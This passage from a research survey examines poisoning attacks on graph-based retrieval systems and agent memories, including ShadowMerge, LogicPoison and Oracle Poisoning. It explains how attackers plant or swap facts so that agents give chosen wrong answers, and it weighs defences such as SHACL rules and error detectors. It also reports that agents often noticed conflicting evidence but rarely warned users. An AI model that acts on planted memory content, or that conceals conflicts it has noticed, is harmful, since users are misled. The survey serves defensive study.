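Degree and betweenness are both calculated within the community. Betweenness measures how often the entity is on the shortest path between two others. The aim is to find a community where the entity is prominent and the summary is short, so that a few edits affect much of the summary.

If degree is a plain count of edges, it affects the score far more than length does. An entity with nine edges, a betweenness of 0.2 and a 500-token summary scores about 1.9. Doubling the summary's length lowers the score by 10%, while raising the number of edges from nine to 19 doubles it. Because communities are nested, the score is mainly used to choose between a small community and the larger ones that contain it. It will tend to favour the larger ones, where the entity has at least as many edges, although Wen and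 colleagues say they want communities of limited size.

The attacker then collects the source passages for the entity and its immediate neighbours and ranks them. Half of a passage's score comes from how central its entity is, 30% from similarity to the question and 20% from emotional tone. GPT-4o rewrites the highest-ranked passages. Rewriting one passage made the system give the attacker's answer to 55.8% of questions. Rewriting two raised this to 81.3%, and rewriting three raised it to 91.2%.

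| Document | Success | PoisonedRAG | Fewest words changed | Average words changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *The Little Prince* | 93.1% | 71.5% | 48 | 155 |
| Wikipedia on the 2007–2008 financial crisis | 89.5% | 68.9% | 76 | 325 |
| Wikipedia on Japan's asset price bubble | 91.2% | 70.8% | 113 | 334 |

Wen and colleagues summarize this as 93.1% success after changing 48 of 94,496 words. However, 48 words was the smallest edit, and the average was 155. The 94,496 figure is probably a count of characters, since English translations of *The Little Prince* have roughly 17,000 words. In that case the average edit changed about 0.9% of the book rather than 0.16%, which is still small but easier to notice.

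The test was also small, with three documents and 20 to 30 questions for each, so one question changes a document's score by three to five percentage points. Each document seems to have been its own collection, and the graph of *The Little Prince* had only 104 entities. In a collection this small, three rewritten passages may contain most of the system's information about an entity. A larger collection would often repeat the original facts elsewhere.

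### Can the attacker do this without seeing the graph?

Wen and colleagues say their attacker cannot see the finished graph, but Chen and colleagues excluded the attack because they judged that it requires a full view of the database. The targeted attack does need each entity's degree and betweenness in the graph, and the lengths of the stored summaries.

Both descriptions could be right if the attacker builds a substitute graph. That is easy when the whole collection is one public Wikipedia page and the software is also public. It is much harder when the collection is a company's private documents. Even with the same text, the model may extract different entities. Wen and colleagues say they made their calculations on the graph itself, so their success rates don't show how well a substitute would work.

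Wen and colleagues' tests of the ranking don't show how well the attack would work without the graph either. Success was 65.3% when the attacker ranked passages by graph position alone, 58.2% by similarity alone and 51.7% by tone alone. Equal weights gave 89.8%, almost as much as the chosen weights. The most useful test for an attacker without a graph would combine similarity and tone, but they don't report one. Even in the similarity-only test, the attacker had already used the graph to narrow down the passages. The targeted figures are therefore best read as results for an attacker who can see the graph or rebuild it closely.

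### Edits that split an entity

The universal attack by Wen and colleagues comes closer to breaking links. It aims to lower accuracy on all questions and works only on the text, so here the claim that the attacker needs no view of the graph holds up. A language model finds the names, pronouns and descriptions that refer to the same thing, then proposes small edits that make the connection less clear. It might replace "he" with a vague noun phrase or change the form of a name. The attacker extracts entities and relations from each version of a passage and keeps the version with the highest score:

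impact = 0.25 × change in entities + 0.25 × change in relations + 0.5 × (1 − similarity to the original)

The last term conflicts with Wen and colleagues' aim of preserving meaning, because it rises as the new passage becomes less similar to the old one. Either the formula contains a misprint or the attack rewards changes in meaning, which could spoil answers without splitting any entity. Separate limits on the size of each edit and on changes in meaning should reduce this problem.

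Wen and colleagues attribute the damage to fragmentation, in which one entity becomes several nodes, each with part of the original's relations. In Microsoft GraphRAG, a changed pronoun can split an entity only within its own chunk, because the system joins chunks by matching names. Fragmentation also affects ranking. If Stuxnet's 30 edges are split 20 and 10 between two nodes, each of those relations has a lower combined degree than before and is more likely to be left out of a crowded prompt.

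Wen and colleagues measured the damage by comparing the graphs built before and after the attack. They used Jaccard similarity, which is the number of items found in both graphs divided by the number found in either.

| System and document | Entities before and after | Original entities kept | Original relations kept | Jaccard, entities | Jaccard, relations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GraphRAG, Wikipedia on the Russo-Ukrainian War | 347, 327 | 56% | 28% | 0.41 | 0.16 |
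| GraphRAG, *The Little Prince* | 104, 97 | 58% | 35% | 0.43 | 0.21 |
| LightRAG, Wikipedia on the Russo-Ukrainian War | 436, 405 | 43% | 14% | 0.29 | 0.08 |
| LightRAG, *The Little Prince* | 163, 131 | 39% | 23% | 0.28 | 0.14 |

These figures are weak evidence of fragmentation, because splitting entities should increase their number, and the number fell in all four cases. The attack changed only 60 words in the article on the Russo-Ukrainian War, yet 151 of GraphRAG's 347 entities disappeared. Some of that loss is probably ordinary variation, since a language model may not extract the same entities from the same text twice. Wen and colleagues could have measured this variation by building two graphs from the clean text and comparing them, but they don't report doing so.

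The effect on answers is more convincing. Accuracy fell from 95% to 50% with GraphRAG and from 90% to 45% with LightRAG. A simpler attack that replaced words with synonyms left both systems at 85%. That attack also required rebuilding the graph, so rebuilding alone is unlikely to explain the 45-point drops.

This test was also small, with two documents and 20 to 30 questions for each. Wen and colleagues give only one accuracy figure per system, and every figure is a multiple of five percent, which fits a test of 20 questions. If there were 20, the attack spoiled nine answers on each system. They say the attack changed 60 of 134,072 words, but the larger number is probably a count of characters, so the true share may be about a quarter of one percent.

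### Swapping names across the whole collection

LogicPoison (Xiao et al., ACL 2026) swaps the names of entities of the same type. The attacker uses a standard name-recognition tool to count how many documents mention each entity, then selects the most frequently mentioned 5% of each type. This count stands in for the number of links an entity has in the graph, so the attacker doesn't need the graph itself. The attacker also selects entities by having a language model list those needed to answer the targeted questions.

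The attacker then puts the selected entities of each type in a list and replaces each one with the entity before it. The last entity replaces the first. With the list France, Kenya, Peru, the changes are:

- France becomes Peru.
- Kenya becomes France.
- Peru becomes Kenya.

A passage stating that Nairobi is in Kenya now places it in France, and a passage about the Kenyan economy that names the shilling as Kenya's currency now names it as France's. The grammar survives, and so do the types, because a country always replaces a country. But the questions keep their original names:

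| Question | Answer from the original text | Answer from the altered text |
|---|---|---|
| Which country is Nairobi in? | Kenya | France |
| What is Kenya's currency? | Shilling | Sol |
| What is the currency of the country that Nairobi is in? | Shilling | Shilling |

The multi-hop question still has the right answer. The path from Nairobi now runs through France instead of Kenya, but it still ends at the shilling. Similarly, in the diagram by Xiao and colleagues, the path from A to C is changed to run through B′ instead of B.

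Exchanging names consistently keeps the graph's links intact and changes only the labels on some nodes. The attack works when a question names one of those entities or has one as its answer. If the attacker expected the question about Nairobi, the attack would probably select Nairobi too, and the question would then lead to facts about another place. The prompt for selecting entities fits this account because it limits the model to the wording of the question. An unstated intermediate entity such as Kenya would therefore be selected only if it was frequent in the collection or another question named it.

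In practice, the exchange of names may miss nicknames, surnames or adjectives such as "Kenyan", and the missed mentions can split an entity or join facts about two different ones. Xiao and colleagues don't separate this damage from the effect of renaming. Their theoretical argument relies on the finding that removing highly connected nodes can break up a network, but exchanging names removes no nodes.

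### What LogicPoison's success rates measure

These are the results with GPT-4o-mini on 500 questions from each test set, again counting any reply without the correct answer string as a success:

| Test set | GraphRAG, PoisonedRAG | GraphRAG, LogicPoison | GFM-RAG, PoisonedRAG | GFM-RAG, LogicPoison | HippoRAG 2, PoisonedRAG | HippoRAG 2, LogicPoison |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 66.8% | 78.4% | 71.6% | 81.0% | 68.0% | 73.6% |
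| 2WikiMultihopQA | 58.6% | 78.4% | 57.2% | 71.6% | 74.8% | 82.8% |
| MuSiQue | 59.6% | 91.4% | 70.0% | 92.6% | 67.2% | 90.2% |

When a language model judged the replies instead, LogicPoison's rates on GraphRAG were even higher, at 92–97%. On HippoRAG 2, its advantage over PoisonedRAG on HotpotQA nearly disappeared (66.2% against 66.0%).

Like other untargeted rates, these include ordinary errors. Given the rough floor of 19% for GraphRAG on 2WikiMultihopQA, LogicPoison probably added about 60 points there. No such floor is available for MuSiQue, where ordinary errors may be common. In *GraphRAG-LTM* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), another graph system, tested with smaller models, had F1 scores of only 24–36% on MuSiQue without an attack.

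A more serious problem is that LogicPoison replaces every mention of a selected entity in every document. If the answer to a question is Kenya, the passages that named Kenya as the answer no longer do. A system that reads the altered text faithfully has to answer wrongly unless the model relies on its own memory. PoisonedRAG leaves the correct passages in place and has to outcompete them. The table therefore compares attackers with very different powers, and LogicPoison's lead is weak evidence of which method is cleverer.

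Xiao and colleagues describe LogicPoison as small and hard to notice. They report that it injects no tokens, compared with 296,813 for PoisonedRAG, but this counts only added text. The attack rewrites the most frequently mentioned names in the collection, potentially in thousands of places. A perplexity-based test barely distinguished altered passages from clean ones, which confirms that the sentences are fluent but doesn't show that a person would overlook a factual error, such as a page that puts Nairobi in France.

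The attack also requires far more access than the term "black-box" suggests. The attacker doesn't see the graph or the model but can read and rewrite the whole collection. An ordinary Wikipedia editor couldn't do this, but a malicious insider or someone who controls the copy that the operator downloads could. However, an attacker with that much control could also simply write the desired answers into the text.

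The results show that a retrieval system fails when someone has removed the correct evidence from its source. This weakness is not specific to graphs, since LogicPoison succeeded even more often on plain text RAG, which has no graph to damage.

### Removing links but keeping the text

To find out how much the links matter, researchers have to damage them without changing the evidence. Tang and colleagues come close to this in one experiment. Their system starts with the ten passages most similar to the question, follows triples to related passages and gives the best ones to the model. The attacker leaves the passages unchanged but deletes 5% of the triples retrieved for each question, beginning with those that connect central entities from different documents.

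On HotpotQA, deleting the connecting triples lowered the answers' F1 from 55.8% to 52.8%, while deleting random triples lowered it only to 55.3%. Losing the connecting triples therefore did more harm than losing ordinary ones, but still not much. The deletions did more harm when Tang and colleagues also replaced words in the questions with near-synonyms to push relevant passages down the ranking. Deleting the triples then lowered the F1 for retrieving supporting facts from 37.9% to 31.3%, compared with a fall from 38.3% to 37.0% with the original questions. The links seem to help partly by leading to evidence that the first search missed.

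A loss of three points is far smaller than the 45 that Wen and colleagues measured, but the two experiments used different systems as well as different attacks. Tang and colleagues used a system that gives the model original passages, which may contain the answer even when a link is missing. GraphRAG and LightRAG rely more on extracted descriptions, so a broken link could do more damage. The universal attack also changes the text behind those descriptions. Running plain text RAG on the same edited documents would help separate the effect of the changed text from that of the broken links. If it still answered most questions correctly while the graph systems failed, the damage would come mainly from how those systems build or use the graph.

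## Poisoned graphs that agents write to and query

An agent is a language model that can call tools, for example to search the web, send an email or query a database. Many agents have a memory that persists between conversations. The system retrieves relevant items from it before each task and may store new ones afterwards, such as a user's preferences or the result of a tool call. Text planted in Microsoft GraphRAG's sources has no effect until the operator rebuilds the index, but an agent's memory can change after every conversation. *SMSR* (2026) points out that an attacker can therefore poison the memory through the same process that makes it useful.

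*MemPoison* (2026) describes workplace assistants in Slack and Discord that extract facts from all members' messages into one shared store, so any member can influence the answers that others get. Even if each user has a separate memory, an attacker can plant text in a web page, document or email that the agent will read. Because the agent acts on what it retrieves, poisoning can cause harmful actions as well as wrong answers.

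A graph-based memory builds its graph from conversations much as GraphRAG builds one from documents. Systems differ in how they handle contradictions. Graphiti, an open-source graph memory, records both when a fact was true and when the system learned it. According to *Graph-based Agent Memory* (2026), it marks a contradicted fact as expired instead of overwriting it. *TOKI* (2026) found in Graphiti's code that a language model decides which of the two relations to treat as current.

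### How ShadowMerge creates a competing relation

Luo, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *ShadowMerge*, attack a shared graph memory from an ordinary user account. The attacker sends one message and cannot see the graph or how the system extracts and retrieves relations. The attacker needs to predict a question that another user will ask, and to know its correct answer.

A plain false statement can get lost during extraction, merging or retrieval, as the Stuxnet passage could in GraphRAG. The memory may also store it under a relation type unrelated to the question.

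ShadowMerge is designed to avoid these failures by creating a relation-channel conflict. A relation channel is the set of relation labels around one entity that the memory treats as equivalent or retrieves together. Two relations conflict if they share an entity and a channel but give different values. Suppose a company's memory contains (large invoices, approved by, finance director). An attacker could try to add (large invoices, authorised by, team leader). If the memory treats "approved by" and "authorised by" as the same relation, a search for who approves large invoices will find both the finance director and the team leader.

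GragPoison's competing relations have much the same structure. ShadowMerge adds a method for getting such a relation through the memory's own processing, using public models and data as stand-ins for the hidden system:

1. **Choose the entity.** The attacker scores each entity in the target question by multiplying three estimates: how reliably a model extracts it, how rarely its name is confused with others, and how often similar questions would lead to its part of the graph.
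2. **Choose the relation.** The attacker picks a label that the system will probably merge with the true one, and a value that supports the wrong answer.
3. **Choose the wording.** A language model writes many versions of the message. The attacker keeps those that name the entity and the value, read naturally, and rank high for the target question but not for unrelated ones.

### What ShadowMerge achieved

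Luo and colleagues tested the attack on agents that used the graph memory of Mem0, a widely used memory framework. GPT-5.5 extracted the relations and answered the questions. Each of the 113 test memories held 20 background interactions, one genuine interaction about the target entity and the attacker's message. They then asked five questions related to that entity. The tasks came from PubMedQA (medical questions), WebShop (product recommendations) and ToolEmu (risky workplace tasks, such as bank transfers). An attack counted as successful only if it produced the attacker's chosen outcome.

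| Attack | Medical | Shopping | Workplace | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain false statement | 35.0% | 44.1% | 7.6% | 28.9% |
| MINJA, adapted | 15.5% | 72.5% | 0.0% | 29.3% |
| GragPoison, adapted | 13.0% | 62.5% | 55.0% | 43.5% |
| ShadowMerge | 94.5% | 90.0% | 97.0% | 93.8% |

MINJA is an earlier attack on text-based memories. After ShadowMerge, the agents completed 97.3% of unrelated tasks correctly, down from 98.4% without an attack, so it did little damage beyond its target.

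The adapted GragPoison is a weak substitute for the original. It sends one message with the false relation and up to three with supporting statements, but its description doesn't mention the claim of recency, which mattered a lot in the original experiments. It also lacks ShadowMerge's search for the best entity and wording. The results show that an attack tuned to this kind of memory beats untuned ones, which is less surprising than a 50-point lead over the original GragPoison would be.

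Luo and colleagues attribute ShadowMerge's lead mainly to retrieval. The memory returned ShadowMerge's relation for 94.8% of target questions and the adapted GragPoison's for 57.9%. But retrieval explains only part of the gap. Dividing each attack's success rate by its retrieval rate suggests that ShadowMerge succeeded almost every time the memory returned its relation, and GragPoison about three-quarters of the time. Ranking may account for some of this difference, since ShadowMerge's relation ranked first in 92% of the cases when retrieved, and GragPoison's in 26%.

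Oddly, conflicts between a true and a false value almost always ended in the attacker's favour. The researchers do not report how often the agent also received the true relation. They told the agents to use relevant evidence from memory and, in the shopping test, to follow any relevant preference rules stored there. An agent cannot look up a colleague's preferences elsewhere, so accepting them from memory is often reasonable.

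The test memories were also tiny. In a smaller test with 10 target entities per dataset, doubling the background interactions to 40 left the average success rate at 90%, but a company's shared memory could hold thousands of interactions.

### Whether a graph makes memory harder to poison

Luo and colleagues did not run the attacks on a text-based memory, so their results do not show whether a graph helps. In *MemoryDojo*, Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026) compared five memory systems after an agent had read one poisoned tool result. They planted an instruction instead of a false fact and counted how often the agent carried it out in later tasks.

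| Memory system | Stored the poison | Retrieved it in later tasks | Carried it out in later tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM (linked notes) | 98.9% | 89.8% | 21.0% |
| Memora (linked facts and conversations) | 97.8% | 86.2% | 20.4% |
| Letta (layered memory) | 98.9% | 64.9% | 15.3% |
| Mem0 (extracted facts) | 60.8% | 56.7% | 7.9% |
| Graphiti (graph) | 98.4% | 33.4% | 7.8% |

Graphiti stored nearly all the poison but retrieved it least often. In one case the researchers inspected, the stored conversation contained the full instruction, but the search returned only extracted facts, which did not include the instruction. This supports the earlier argument that graph extraction can filter out planted commands. When the instruction did reach the agent, the agent carried it out 23% of the time, about the same as with A-MEM, Letta and Memora.

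ShadowMerge, an attack designed for graphs, loses much less. In a small check on workplace tasks, it succeeded 80% of the time on Graphiti and 92% on Mem0. Graphiti's handling of contradictions did not prevent this and might even help an attacker, because if Graphiti keeps a planted relation over the true one, the true one expires. Updating facts is also a known weakness of these systems. *Ground Truth First* (2026) cites a test of consolidating conflicting facts on which Mem0 scored 18 out of 100 and Zep, the commercial service built on Graphiti, scored 7.

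Some graph memories retrieve planted material often. In *Do Agents Dream of False Memories?* (2026), a memory that links all sessions in one graph retrieved a planted item almost every time, whether the user asked about it immediately or six turns later.

### Oracle Poisoning changes the database itself

Some agents query a graph that they did not build from conversations. *Oracle Poisoning* (Kereopa-Yorke, Diaz and colleagues, 2026) studied a production graph of about 42 million nodes that describes a large body of software, including which functions call each other and which packages a project depends on. Agents query it through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way of connecting agents to tools. The attacker writes false nodes, links or properties directly into the database, so the false data does not have to pass through an extraction step. The same is true of false triples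 in a public graph.

The researchers designed six scenarios and, with permission, added 19 nodes to the production graph for the first five. They later removed them all.

| Scenario | Nodes added | False conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Fake package | 3 | Version 99.0.1 is the latest |
| Hidden dependency | 3 | A malicious library belongs in the project |
| Invented security check | 3 | The code blocks SQL injection |
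| Rerouted security logs | 4 | The company is collecting its security events |
| Unsafe code examples | 6 | Insecure code is the standard pattern |
| Edited properties | 0 | Developers have fixed an SQL injection flaw |

SQL injection is an attack in which input from a user runs as a database command. In the third scenario, the attacker added to the graph a function that supposedly cleans the input before it reaches the database, but that function does not exist in the real code. Before the attack, the agent said it could not confirm that such a check existed. Afterwards, it followed the false links and concluded that the risk appeared to be under control.

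The main experiment repeated this scenario 30 times with each of nine models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. One of the 270 trials timed out, and the model accepted the false security check in the other 269. Under stricter scoring, six of Claude Sonnet 4.6's 30 answers were mixed, which lowers its acceptance rate to 80%. The other models stay at 100%.

These trials measured only whether a model accepts what the graph returns. The tool ignored the agent's query and always returned the same three false nodes, so they did not have to be retrieved from among 42 million others. A repeat with a live database gave the same rates, but the question still pointed directly to the poisoned function. The agent had no other tool and was instructed to answer yes or no. A careful human reviewer in that position might well have said yes too, but the researchers did not test any.

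Acceptance fell sharply when the researchers changed the question or the poison. When asked to analyse the function's security in general, Claude Sonnet 4.6 accepted the false check in 3% of trials, GPT-5-mini in 7% and Gemini 2.5 Pro in 55%. None of these three models accepted a function with a suspicious name such as *hack_sanitize_v2*. Models mostly rejected the unsafe code examples because they recognised the code itself as dangerous.

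### Tool results and pasted text

Kereopa-Yorke and colleagues also pasted the graph's output into the prompt as text and compared this with a real tool call and a simulated one, for which they wrote the tool's message by hand.

| Model | Pasted text | Simulated tool call | Real tool call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 96.7% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-4o | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-5.1 | 0% | 100% | 100% |

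The researchers conclude that tests with pasted text can make a model look safe when it is not. The result for GPT-5.1 supports that warning, but it is less clear that the tool call caused the change, because the instructions and data format also differed. In another pasted-text test, GPT-5.1 accepted the false check every time when the node names began with "SecurityTest_V2_", a label the researchers had added to make cleanup easier, and never after they removed the label. A label that marks the data as a test should make a model more suspicious, so GPT-5.1's answers to pasted text seem to depend on small changes in wording.

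A separate experiment with Claude Sonnet 4.6 suggests the opposite. The model accepted the false check in every trial where the data arrived in a user's message, but in only 75% of trials where the same data arrived as plain text in a tool message.

The effect of delivering false information through a tool call may depend on the kind of tool. Yang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, gave six models false information through different routes. The models repeated false search results about equally often whether they came from a tool (75%) or from the user (77%). They repeated false calculations 40% of the time when a code-running tool returned them, but only 2% of the time when the user supplied them. A graph query is partly like a search and partly like a computation, so these results don't show how often models would repeat false information from a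 graph.

### Which attacker is more realistic

An attacker needs only a user account to carry out ShadowMerge, but the target must have a graph memory that several users share, with no limits on whose statements can affect whom. Such systems may be less common than the paper implies. Mem0 has removed graph memory from its open-source package and now offers it only on its hosted platform, which Luo and colleagues did not test. Shared assistants do exist, though, and a user who can talk to one can usually write to its memory.

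Oracle Poisoning requires write access to the database. In the production system, any employee with an authenticated session could change the graph, because the agents' tools connected through a shared login that could also write. Kereopa-Yorke and colleagues describe this arrangement as common. They also reviewed the public documentation of four other code-analysis products and judged one, Sourcegraph with its assistant Cody, highly exposed, but they did not attack any of the four.

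The weakness behind Oracle Poisoning is easier to fix. An agent that answers questions about code doesn't need to edit the graph, so the operator can give it a read-only login. An attacker then can't change the graph through the agent's tools, but could still corrupt the process that loads data into it. An agent's memory can't be read-only, because the agent has to store new information there. Zep's *Memory MCP Server tools simplified* lists a tool for adding memories and one for searching them. An attack like ShadowMerge is therefore the more realistic threat to a company that has restricted database access, if its users share a memory.

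### Whether agents check other sources

In one trial of the invented security check, the agent also searched the team's work items (records of planned and completed tasks) and found no mention of the new function. It dismissed this, saying that work items do not cover every code change, and kept its conclusion.

Agents did better when they had direct evidence against the graph's claim. Kereopa-Yorke and colleagues gave three models a second tool that searched the source code and reported that the function did not exist. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro never accepted the graph's claim in ten trials each, and GPT-5-mini accepted it in two of eight. Most answers pointed out the contradiction or rejected the claim. This is encouraging, but the test was small and the second source was unambiguous. It shows that models can use contradictory evidence once they have it, but leaves open whether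 they would look for it in a system with dozens of tools.

Yang, Song and colleagues found that agents often notice a problem without telling the user. Across 14 models, agents repeated plausible false search results 68% of the time, and 56% of the time on questions they had answered correctly without searching. They often made extra tool calls when results were false, especially when running code. Two Qwen models mentioned a conflict in their reasoning in at least 88% of the runs where they repeated a false calculation. Yet across search and code, only 4% of the final answers that repeated false information included a warning to the user.

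Telling agents to verify conflicting results with further tool calls reduced the rate only slightly, from 75% to 70% for search and from 40% to 30% for code, but the extra calls went to the same corrupted tool. Similarly, an agent that queries a poisoned graph again will usually get the same false relation.

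## Schema constraints and error detection as filters for false facts

It is safest to find false triples before any system retrieves them. This is easier to automate for a graph than for text because every triple has the same three parts, which software can test against schema constraints, the rules about which triples a graph may contain. Software can also compare a triple with the rest of the graph or with outside text.

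### Rules about what a triple may contain

Five kinds of rule are common:

- A type rule limits the entities that a relation may connect. The permitted type of head entity is the relation's domain, and the permitted type of tail entity is its range. "Place of birth" might have people as its domain and places as its range.
- A disjointness rule prevents anything from belonging to two incompatible classes, such as people and cities.
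- A cardinality rule sets a minimum or maximum number of values. A minimum can reveal deletions, for example when a film no longer has a director.
- A single-value rule is a cardinality rule with a maximum of one.
- A date-order rule requires one date to come before another, such as birth before death.

Many operators write these rules in SHACL, the Shapes Constraint Language, a web standard for checking graphs in the RDF format. W3C finished the standard in 2017, and the newest draft is *SHACL 1.2 Core* (2026). In the draft's introductory example, a person may have at most one Social Security number, may work only for entities that the graph classes as companies, and may have no other properties. SHACL can also express disjointness and compare dates.

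A SHACL validator produces a report of violations, each with a severity, and the operator decides what to do about them. According to *A Review of SHACL* (2021), many mainstream RDF databases have a validator built in, and some can refuse a change that breaks a rule. SHACL 1.2 lets operators attach a severity directly to a single constraint, which makes it easier to treat rules differently (W3C, *WG Revision*).

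Wikidata's editors write similar rules, called property constraints, and almost every property has at least one. For example, place of birth generally has one value (*Help:Property constraints portal/Single value*), and a type rule says that an item with a date of birth should be a human or an animal (*Help:Property constraints portal/Subject class*). Subclasses count, so a skyscraper satisfies a type rule that requires a building.

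Wikidata saves a value that violates one of these constraints and shows the editor a warning, according to a task on Wikimedia Phabricator, the tracker for work on Wikimedia's software. Constraints can be mandatory, normal or suggestions, but the software enforces none of them. It runs the checks only for logged-in users, so an anonymous editor does not see the warning. *Constraint-a-thon* (Peel, 2022) quotes Wikidata's description of constraints as "hints, not firm restrictions". An attacker can therefore ignore them and hope that no other editor looks through the list of violations.

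An attacker may also be able to get around type rules by giving an entity a false type, because a SHACL validator takes types from triples in the graph. For example, an attacker who first adds a triple classing Albert Einstein as a place can then make him a filming location without breaking the range rule. A disjointness rule between people and places would catch the first triple, provided that the graph also classes Einstein as a person.

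### Five false facts about Marie Curie

Suppose a graph correctly records that Marie Curie was a person, was born in Warsaw in 1867 and studied at the University of Paris. It has no date of death for her. An attacker tries to add five false triples, each harder to catch than the last.

| False triple | Rule that catches it |
|---|---|
| (Marie Curie, place of birth, polonium) | Range: a birthplace must be a place |
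| (Marie Curie, instance of, city) | Disjointness: a person cannot be a city |
| (Marie Curie, date of death, 1850) | Date order: death cannot come before birth |
| (Marie Curie, place of birth, Kraków) | Single value: the graph already has Warsaw |
| (Marie Curie, educated at, University of Vienna) | None |

The rule catches the fourth triple only because the graph already contains the correct city, Warsaw. If Warsaw were missing, or if the attacker replaced it instead of adding a second city, Kraków would pass. The rule also does not show which city is wrong. A database that allows only one value keeps whichever was added first, so a planted "Kraków" could block an editor from adding "Warsaw".

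The fifth triple passes because it describes something that could have happened. Vienna has a university, people study at universities, and many people attend more than one, so rejecting the triple requires evidence about Curie herself.

Attackers have good reason to choose falsehoods of this kind, and most of the attacks described so far use them. In the KG-RAG attack, Zhao and colleagues choose wrong answers of the type the question asks for. In the 2024 attack on embedding models, Zhao and colleagues replace a relation with another that often occurs with the same entities, so that a place, for example, still appears where the relation calls for one. LogicPoison swaps countries only with other countries.

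Other rules might still catch part of the KG-RAG attack. In the film example, the false triple linking Manchester to England would break a single-value rule if the graph already placed the town in Massachusetts and allowed only one location. When the attack cannot find a suitable path, it links the question to the wrong answer through a random entity, which would often break a type rule.

### Plausibility scores

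Statistical detectors look for triples that fit poorly with the rest of the graph. Researchers developed them mainly to find mistakes in automatic extraction. *A Survey of Task-Oriented Knowledge Graph Reasoning* (2025) reports that roughly 600,000 triples, about 26% of the total, are wrong in NELL, a graph that software built from web pages.

The simplest detectors reuse knowledge graph embeddings such as TransE, which gives each triple the score

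score(h, r, t) = −‖h + r − t‖

where h, r and t are the vectors of the head, relation and tail, and ‖ ‖ is the length of a vector. A perfect fit scores zero, and worse fits have lower scores. Suppose the vectors for Curie and "place of birth" add up to (4, 3). If Warsaw is at (4, 3.5), the true triple scores −0.5. If Kraków is at (3.4, 2.2), the false one scores −1, and polonium at (0, 0) scores −5. A cut-off of −2 removes polonium, which the range rule would have caught anyway, and keeps Kraków. A cut-off of −0.8 removes Kraków too, but would also remove any true triple that scores below −0.8.

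Other detectors check whether the rest of the graph supports a triple. HEAR, for example, uses the paths between the triple's two entities. If Curie's sister was born in Warsaw, the path through the sister makes Warsaw more credible as Curie's birthplace. An attacker can add such support too. GragPoison already adds relations that support its false one, though nobody seems to have tested it against a path-based detector.

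Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Contrastive Knowledge Graph Error Detection*, introduced CAGED, which compares two views of each triple's surroundings. It turns every triple into a node. In one view, it links the triple to others that share its head entity, and in the other, to those that share its tail entity. A neural network learns a representation of the triple from each view, and training pushes the two representations of the same triple together. If they still disagree afterwards, the triple probably doesn't belong where it is. CAGED combines this signal with the TransE distance:

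confidence = σ(similarity of the two representations − λ‖h + r − t‖)

Here σ converts the result to a number between 0 and 1, and λ sets how much the distance counts.

The researchers tested CAGED on graphs in which 5% of the triples were false. The table shows how many of the triples that CAGED rated as the least credible 5% were false.

| Graph | TransE | CAGED |
|---|---|---|
| FB15K | 48.8% | 59.5% |
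| WN18RR | 33.1% | 46.9% |
| NELL-995 | 38.3% | 51.6% |

CAGED is clearly better, but neither method is accurate enough to delete triples automatically. In a graph of 100,000 triples with the NELL-995 error rates, deleting the 5,000 least credible would remove 2,580 false triples and 2,420 true ones, and leave 2,420 false ones. Catching three-quarters of the false triples would require flagging 15,000, of which about 11,200 would be true. CAGED is more useful for deciding which triples people should check first, because 85% of the least credible 1% were false.

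These figures may also overstate how well the detectors work, because most benchmarks create errors by replacing an entity at random. Zhang and colleagues point out that this can produce triples such as (Newton, nationality, Google), while real errors look more like (Bruce Lee, place of birth, China), which is wrong because Lee was born in San Francisco's Chinatown. They are criticizing the data used to train earlier detectors, but the criticism applies to test data too. They say only that they followed previous studies for their own test data, so it is unclear how many of its errors were of this harder, more realistic kind.

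### Checking triples against outside text

*Schema-Aware Planning with Hybrid Knowledge Toolset for Knowledge Graph Triple Verification* (Ma, Ou and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer benchmark that excludes the easiest errors. The researchers drew three test sets of 1,000 triples from each of two graphs. They made half of each set false by replacing one entity with another of the same type, and checked by hand that none of the altered triples happened to be true. The false triples resemble the fifth one about Curie, although nobody chose them to mislead a particular reader.

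The researchers built an agent called SHARP that plans how to check a triple and then gathers evidence. Three of its tools look up definitions, neighbours and paths in the graph, and two search Wikipedia and the web. They compared SHARP with embedding models and with Qwen3-Max, the language model that SHARP uses, answering without retrieved evidence. The shares of false triples rejected are calculated here from the published accuracy and recall.

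| Method | FB15K-237, true accepted | FB15K-237, false rejected | Wikidata5M, true accepted | Wikidata5M, false rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TransE | 94% | 39% | 49% | 50% |
| RotatE | 97% | 36% | 52% | 49% |
| Qwen3-Max alone | 65% | 88% | 53% | 96% |
| SHARP | 83% | 92% | 89% | 98% |

The embedding models accepted over 60% of the false triples from FB15K-237. On Wikidata5M they did no better than chance, because the test used entities absent from training. The language model rejected most false triples, but it also rejected nearly half of the true ones from Wikidata5M, perhaps because those facts were obscure.

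SHARP did much better on both counts, and outside text was an important reason. Without the Wikipedia and web tools, its overall accuracy fell from 87.1% to 75.7% on FB15K-237 and from 93.6% to 80.5% on Wikidata5M. Removing the graph tools lowered accuracy almost as much, to 78.4% and 83.7%.

Even SHARP could reject far more true triples than false ones if it checked a whole graph. Half of the test triples were false, whereas in a well-kept graph the share might be 1%. At its Wikidata5M rates, in a graph of 100,000 triples with 1,000 false ones, SHARP would correctly reject about 980 triples and mistakenly reject about 10,900. Ma and colleagues recommend the agent for selective or supervised checks, with a curator reviewing the difficult cases.

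An attacker could also plant the same falsehood on Wikipedia or the web, where the agent looks for evidence. The experiment did not test this attack. For a company's private graph, there may be no outside text to consult.

### False triples planted by the owner

*Making Theft Useless* (Wang, Lv and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct test of cleaning a deliberately poisoned graph, although the researchers wanted the poison to survive. It proposes that the owner of a valuable graph add false triples so that a stolen copy gives wrong answers. The method, AURA, attaches an encrypted tag to every node and edge. The owner's system reads the tags with a secret key, which a thief lacks, and discards the false material after retrieval.

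AURA first finds a small set of entities that includes at least one end of every edge in the graph. For each one, it generates two kinds of falsehood. A link prediction model suggests plausible but wrong values for existing relations, and a language model invents a similar entity, to which AURA copies the original's relations. AURA then keeps whichever falsehood changes a test system's answers the most. Without the key, systems failed on 94–96% of the questions they had previously answered correctly, across four datasets and four language models.

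Wang and colleagues then tried to clean MetaQA, a graph about films, after adding 252,145 false triples.

| Cleaning method | False triples caught |
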